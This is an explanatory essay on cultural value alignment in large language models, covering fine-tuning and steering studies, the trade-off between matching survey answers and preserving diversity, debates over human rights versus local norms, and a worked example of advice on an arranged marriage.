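In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared an American model (Gemma3-12B), a Polish model (Bielik-11B-v3) and a Chinese model (Qwen3-4B) with World Values Survey answers from 63 groups of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models matched its home country best, and Qwen matched Chinese people worse than any other model matched any of the three countries.

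They then fine-tuned the models on the five groups each had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. Bielik's overall mismatch fell by 16.8%, and its answers improved for all five groups. However, its five worst-matched groups, previously all elderly Americans, were now all elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning moved the bias instead of removing it. The new list alone doesn't prove this, because some groups must always be in the bottom five, even if the answers for them haven't become worse.

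Steering changes the numbers with which a model represents text as it reads. Dang and colleagues gave each model the same dilemma with opposite choices, such as a secular one and a traditional one, and recorded the numbers for each. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, v, which they added to the model's internal numbers, h:

h′ = h + α · v

A larger α pushes the model harder towards secular choices, and a negative one pushes it towards traditional choices. The method needs no retraining, but it didn't allow Dang and colleagues to control the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map separately. They measured the side effect with a ratio:

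E = size of the change on the other axis / size of the change on the intended axis

The ratio would be 0 if steering moved a model only along the intended axis, but it was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A developer might want a model to be more respectful of religion for users in a country that is both religious and tolerant. With a ratio of 0.75, every step towards traditional values would also move the model three quarters of a step towards survival values, which are associated with less tolerance of outsiders.

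The two axes are also related among people. Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 across countries, so a country one standard deviation more secular is on average about half a standard deviation more self-expressive. The models' ratios suggest a stronger link, but the comparison is rough because the ratios use different units and don't reflect the direction of the side effect. Combining steering with the detailed profile reduced the ratio to 0.53 in Llama, but it also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 61% to as low as 53%.

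### Closer to people on average, but less varied

A model can also match people's answers better by losing the differences between them. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) on survey answers from 14 countries. Each model then answered 31 questions as each of 80 people per country, using a profile of the person's age, sex, education and other characteristics.

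For questions with ordered options, they scored the similarity of two answers from 0 for opposite ends of the scale to 1 for identical answers, much as Wightman and colleagues did.

Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100, so they range from 0 to 100.

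Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by 1.7 points for Gemma and up to 11.9 for Mistral. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in all six models. Among real people it was 37.9. In one version of Gemma, diversity fell to 0.5, so the model gave nearly the same answers for people from different countries, such as Nigerians and Australians.

Part of the trade-off comes from how alignment is scored. Suppose 60% of people in every country answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time matches a randomly chosen person with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers yes matches with probability 0.6. The second model scores higher on alignment even though it never gives the answer that 40% of people chose.

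The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did, and used little more than one option per question on average, compared with 3.61 among people. Comparing the full distribution of answers, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did, would penalise a model for such uniform answers.

Low diversity reflects a loss of individual differences as well as national ones, since two people from different countries also differ as individuals, and most disagreement about values is within countries. A model fine-tuned this way could be worse than the original for a user whose views are unusual in their country, even though it scores higher.

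### Whose values should count

One argument for matching answers to local values is that users' circumstances differ. Pourdavood points out that people in Bangladesh and Sweden who follow the same advice may face different laws and social consequences. Governments also want systems that suit their countries, and OpenAI offers them a version of ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture".

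The main objection is that a country's average opinion includes its prejudices. A model that matched local opinion on whether men make better leaders would give women worse advice in countries where more people believe they do. Zhou and colleagues found that the models furthest from Western values contradicted human rights principles more often, which hints at this conflict. A national average also predicts little about an individual user, as Wightman and colleagues found in Europe.

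Holding models to common principles would protect users from the worst local norms. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms, such as "good", to human rights law. This would give the public an outside standard for judging the model, instead of leaving the company to decide what those terms mean.

Pourdavood replies that the Universal Declaration comes mainly from Western liberal thought. But human rights aren't only a Western project, and Zhou and colleagues also compared models' answers with regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The more practical difficulty is that rights set only a minimum. They rule out slavery, but much of the advice people want is about questions that rights don't settle, such as whether an eldest son should move abroad.

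Another approach is to describe several views and let the user decide. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to answer most moral questions by explaining the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. The models should still state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. In one example, a user asks about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The example's good answer explains why communities value jirgas and why some of their rulings attract criticism, while its bad answer says that modern courts should replace them.

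OpenAI also limits how far it adapts its own models to different countries. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization can affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Outside developers have more freedom, because the *Model Spec* lets them instruct a model to argue for one side of a moral question. A religious organisation, for example, could build an adviser that follows its teaching.

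Presenting several views still requires deciding how much space each gets. OpenAI tells its models to consider how widely people accept a view and how well the evidence supports it. Views on abortion differ greatly between Sweden and Nigeria, so a model has to weigh them by either world opinion, which may seem foreign to users in both countries, or local opinion, which brings back the problem of matching the majority. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

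A model could instead follow the individual's values and treat their country only as background. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an Anthropic study of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, suggests that Claude already does much of this when users make their values clear. Claude usually supported those values and strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of cases, often when users valued rule-breaking or rejected morality.

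This approach isn't culturally neutral either, because the idea that the user should decide is individualist. A user may sincerely want their parents to choose for them, or may repeat the family's view because of pressure. However, a model can help someone who cares a lot about their parents' wishes without assuming that everyone in the country does. Because people in one country disagree so much, the user's own words are usually better evidence of their values than a national average. Human rights can still set limits on what the model will help with.

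### Advice on an arranged marriage

In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a user's family wants them to marry someone educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the user feels no emotional connection. The relatives say feelings grow after commitment, and they have already started making plans. The user asks what to do and, in some versions, adds "I am from India".

To match local values, a model would need to know what Indians think about a person in this position. The audit's benchmark for this dilemma came from a question about respect for authority, which is a poor substitute. Even a good survey would give a national average, and India's regions differ about as much as the United States and Japan do. An answer based on that average might only repeat the relatives' argument to someone who has heard it and still has doubts.

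The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses. If the user can't refuse, the marriage is forced, and the model should say so and explain where to find help, whatever most people around the user believe. If the user can refuse, the declaration doesn't settle whether they should accept.

A balanced answer could explain why some people trust their family's judgement and others want an emotional connection first. That might help someone who is undecided, but the user asked for advice, and the wedding plans are going ahead.

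A model that adapts to the individual would find out whether the user feels able to say no, and whether they object to arranged marriage or only to this match. A user who is happy for their family to make introductions may want help declining this one without a quarrel, while one who wants to choose a partner alone needs a different conversation with their parents.

The user's country still matters because it affects the law, the likely consequences of refusing and who could mediate. The model might suggest asking the family to pause the plans, meeting the person again, and talking to a relative whom the parents trust. An evaluator might rate this advice as more collectivist than "follow your heart", but it leaves the user just as free to refuse and may make refusing easier.
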